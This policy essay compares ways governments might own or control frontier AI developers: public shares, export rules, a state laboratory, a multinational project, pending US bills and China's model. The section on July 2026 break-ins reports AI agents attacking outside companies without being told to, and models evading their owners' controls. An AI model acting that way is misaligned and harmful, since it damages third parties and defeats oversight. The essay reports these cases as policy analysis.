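The government could also become a shareholder in AI companies. Thierer mentions reports that American officials have held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about taking shares or part of the profits. OpenAI has reportedly discussed a 5 per cent stake, according to *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each large AI company, through a 50 per cent tax paid in shares.

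The best argument for a public stake is that developers benefit from public research grants, defence contracts and energy projects, so the public should get some of the profit. India may take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI for this reason, after supporting it with public money and computing power. But the payments to each person could be small. If a developer were worth $1 trillion, a 5 per cent stake would be worth about $150 for each American, and a fund that paid out 4 per cent a year would pay each of them about $6 a year. A 50 per cent stake would pay each of them about $60 a year.

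How much control the shares give depends on the votes attached to them. Kalash wants a separate public fund to hold the shares, with few votes or none and no say over what models may answer. He fears the government would otherwise regulate a company it partly owned too leniently. A government with half the shares would bear half the loss whenever its regulators reduced the company's profits. It might also feel obliged to rescue a developer that never became profitable, so he wants a rule against automatic bailouts.

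A stake designed this way avoids the worst conflicts of interest, but it mainly shares the money and gives the public hardly any control over frontier AI.

### Control without ownership

The phrase "soft nationalization" has two meanings. Thierer uses it to mean public shares and profit-sharing. Others use it to mean a state gradually gaining control of developers without owning them, through contracts, export rules and a say over who may use a model. Kalash thinks that nationalisation usually begins with steps like these and that it has already started.

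This approach lets a government increase its control as models become more dangerous, while the researchers stay in their jobs. The American government has already used export law to shut down a model, and it has asked developers to get officials' approval for their early customers.

Each step has its own legal basis and department, so nobody has to defend the whole arrangement, and Congress may never vote on whether the state should control frontier AI. If something goes wrong, officials can blame the company, and the company can say it followed official advice.

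### A state laboratory

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, forecast in a 2024 essay that the American government would have some kind of AI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought a start-up could not protect such a powerful technology from foreign spies. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that a government project might be better. Kalash considers outright seizure unlikely in most democracies.

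A single government project could have military security and would not need to rush out a model before a competitor did. An elected president would be responsible for it. The Manhattan Project weakens the security argument, however, because Klaus Fuchs gave its designs to Moscow even though it was a secret Army programme.

Full nationalisation would give the president, who already commands the army, control of the best models, which is close to the starting point of the coup scenarios. It would also be expensive, since the constitution requires the government to compensate the owners. The government would get the weights and the machines, but the researchers could leave.

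### Public computers and a multinational project

A government can instead build computing capacity for universities, small companies and its own testers, without regulating developers. Its staff could then check what developers tell them, which seems useful under any of the other proposals because a regulator who cannot test a model has to trust its developer. However, this capacity would give the government no power to stop developers, and public machines are far smaller than those of the leading developers.

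A multinational project would go furthest in sharing control. Several states would pay for one laboratory, own its weights together and vote on their use, much as the Baruch Plan would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. If the United States had 60 of 100 votes and releasing a model needed 75, it could block a release but could approve one only with partners who held at least 15 more votes. The members could also encrypt the stored weights and divide the key, so that no country could run a stolen copy alone. But the country with the data centre might seize the weights while the chips were using them to run the model.

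The best argument for such a project is that its members would not have to rely on Washington's goodwill or each pay for their own frontier model. The hardest problem is China's role. The project would be an alliance racing against China unless China joined, and then each side would have to risk exposing its most valuable secrets to the other.

States could also agree not to build superintelligence until they knew how to do it safely. The United States would give up its lead, and inspections could reveal secrets. Both ideas are far from what governments are doing now. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the United States and nine partners promised in a November declaration to work together against theft and smuggling of AI technology. They did not agree to build or own a model together. American and Chinese officials had discussed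 an emergency channel for serious AI incidents in September, but the channel was not yet operating.

### Five tests

The entries below are judgements, since nobody has tried most of these proposals on a frontier developer.

| Proposal | Accountability to voters | Resistance to capture by one leader | Security of the weights | Effect on foreign rivals | Technical competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
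| General law | Low | High while several developers compete | Up to each company | Little change | High |
| Outside evaluators | Low if voluntary, moderate if a law requires them | High | Somewhat better | Little change | High, if evaluators keep up |
| Licences | Moderate | Low if one official decides, higher with a judge | Better, if the licence requires it | Delays may help them catch up | High at developers, uncertain at the agency |
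| Public shares | Low without votes | High without votes | No change | Little change | High |
| Gradual state control | Low | Low | Better | Dependent states look for other suppliers | High |
| State laboratory | Moderate | Very low | Probably best | Strongest reason to race or sabotage | Depends on who stays |
| Public research capacity | Moderate | Moderate | No change at developers | Small | Low at first |
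| Multinational project | Indirect | High if no member can act alone | More people and places to guard | Reassures members, may alarm outsiders | High, but slow to decide |

Few people have access to the model in a state laboratory, so this option does best on security and worst on capture. A law that required outside evaluation and let a judge stop a model would avoid the worst entries in the table. Governments could combine this law with public research capacity, so that the judge heard from experts who did not work for a developer.

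### Owners who cannot control, and competitors who do not check

Public ownership gives citizens control only if their representatives can find out what officials are doing and stop them. American voters in a sense own the country's nuclear arsenal, yet in 1949 a senator who had written the law on it did not know how many bombs there were. If a secret AI laboratory reported to the president, Congress would have little power over it beyond control of its budget. A company listed on the stock exchange might have to disclose more to the public than such a laboratory would.

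Competition limits private owners' power over prices and lets a customer who dislikes one developer's rules go to another. It is a weaker check on a danger that all the developers create, because each has a reason to release its next model before a competitor does, even if all of them would prefer to slow down.

The developers are also less independent of one another than they appear. Anthropic rents machines from its competitors Google and SpaceXAI, and the largest developers all depend on chips from a few suppliers. A president could ask all of them for a favour at the same meeting. Under the accord, they will meet regularly to set standards. This is sensible for safety, but the companies could also agree on limits that suit them. Plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged agreement to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*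 (2026).

### The break-ins of July 2026

Supporters of public control can point to break-ins by AI companies' own systems. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Both companies have money, expert staff and a strong commercial reason to avoid such incidents. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, points out that the companies write their own rules while their models hack other companies.

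Opponents of public control can reply that no government has shown it would do better. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects Congress to ask whether staffing and leadership changes have weakened the twice-renamed federal body that tests frontier models. The firm also mentions staff and budget cuts at the federal cybersecurity agency. In June the Commerce Department shut down two models worldwide over a technique that, by Anthropic's account, also worked on weaker models.

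That reply is strong against a state laboratory, which would have to contain its own models, but weaker against Jacobs's bill, which leaves containment to the developers and fines them if they break the rules. An agency can enforce those rules without being able to contain the models itself, although it needs enough experts to understand how a failure happened.

Changing a model's owner might also not help much if the model evades its owner's controls. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that some AI systems now have power of their own, and that laws should treat them as a separate force in society alongside people, states and companies. They are describing what the systems do, not claiming that the systems are persons. The July agents fit the description in one respect, since they attacked a company that nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack.

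### What Washington has built

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. The administration now calls AI "super intelligence", so the title does not limit the accord to future systems. Amazon and Microsoft, which own much of the computing power that these developers rent, did not sign.

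Each company promised four layers of control.

1. Internal controls watch what a model can do and whether it tries to get into computer systems it should not enter.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees repairs.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported, and praised the companies for policing themselves. The accord's text says only that it may make sense to turn the promises into law over time.

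Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that a voluntary promise can still have legal effects. Regulators could accuse a company of deceiving its customers if it advertised audits and then skipped them. A judge might also treat the four layers as the normal standard of care, even in a case against a company that never signed. These effects depend on somebody noticing the breach and suing.

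Officials met the six companies on 3 December to set deadlines. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. It must also announce by then how it will put the internal controls in place. The companies committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date.

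Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, so the Force offers little protection against a president who wants to misuse it.

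The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to do its work. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force will ask the President's science advisers to study AI's risks. Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, will build a system for developers to report break-ins and failed safeguards. The Force's leaders warned that late reports "will not be tolerated", but they discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting. The Force's announced duties do not include ordering a developer to stop a model. The government still depends on the powers of individual departments for that, such as the export controls it used in June.

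### Bills for the new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. If every member voted, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a presidential veto. Any law on frontier AI therefore needs either Trump's consent or many Republican votes.

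Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several of the competing bills, which differ most in who would have the power to stop a model.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what ground |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary, by emergency order | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The homeland security secretary | Certain catastrophic incidents |
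| SAFE AI Act outline | The federal government, with emergency powers | A serious and immediate danger |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A near-term risk above a fixed level of harm |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, by banning release in advance | The model meets a definition of superintelligence |

The FRONTIER Act would also require independent audits and incident reports. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking it to protect stricter state laws and cover AI systems that help build their successors. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. The SAFE AI Act, from Jacobs and two colleagues, would also let states set stricter rules.

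Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes the AI Kill Switch Act as covering systems that officials judge capable of catastrophic harm. If the bill's wording matches that description, officials could act before a disaster rather than only after one. Sanders's bill defines superintelligence partly by the ability to speed up AI research and enter secure systems without permission. Some current models can do both, so the bill's ban could cover them too, unless its other criteria exclude them.

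AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on 4 December about which ideas would be included in a final law. Public opinion may add some pressure, since 64 per cent of Americans in a September poll thought AI was developing too fast. Chip controls have advanced further than the safety bills. House leaders of both parties support adding them to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, though such a law would not settle who controls the models that American companies build.

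### How Beijing directs its developers

China has not nationalised its leading developers either. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say the state treats AI as a strategic industry, as infrastructure with its own security rules, and as a publisher whose content it regulates. A company that offers a chatbot to the public may first have to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm, which is in effect a licensing system that covers political content as well as safety.

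Beijing also uses shares differently from Kalash's passive fund. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. The stake is too small to bring in much money, but it came with a board seat for a representative of the state. Officials can also decide which chips a developer gets, as they did when they held back NVIDIA's H200.

These powers leave Chinese developers some freedom, and Moonshot still publishes its weights. But a developer that disagrees with the government has no independent court to turn to, because Chinese judges answer to the Communist Party. Anthropic, by contrast, could sue the Pentagon, and it won in California.
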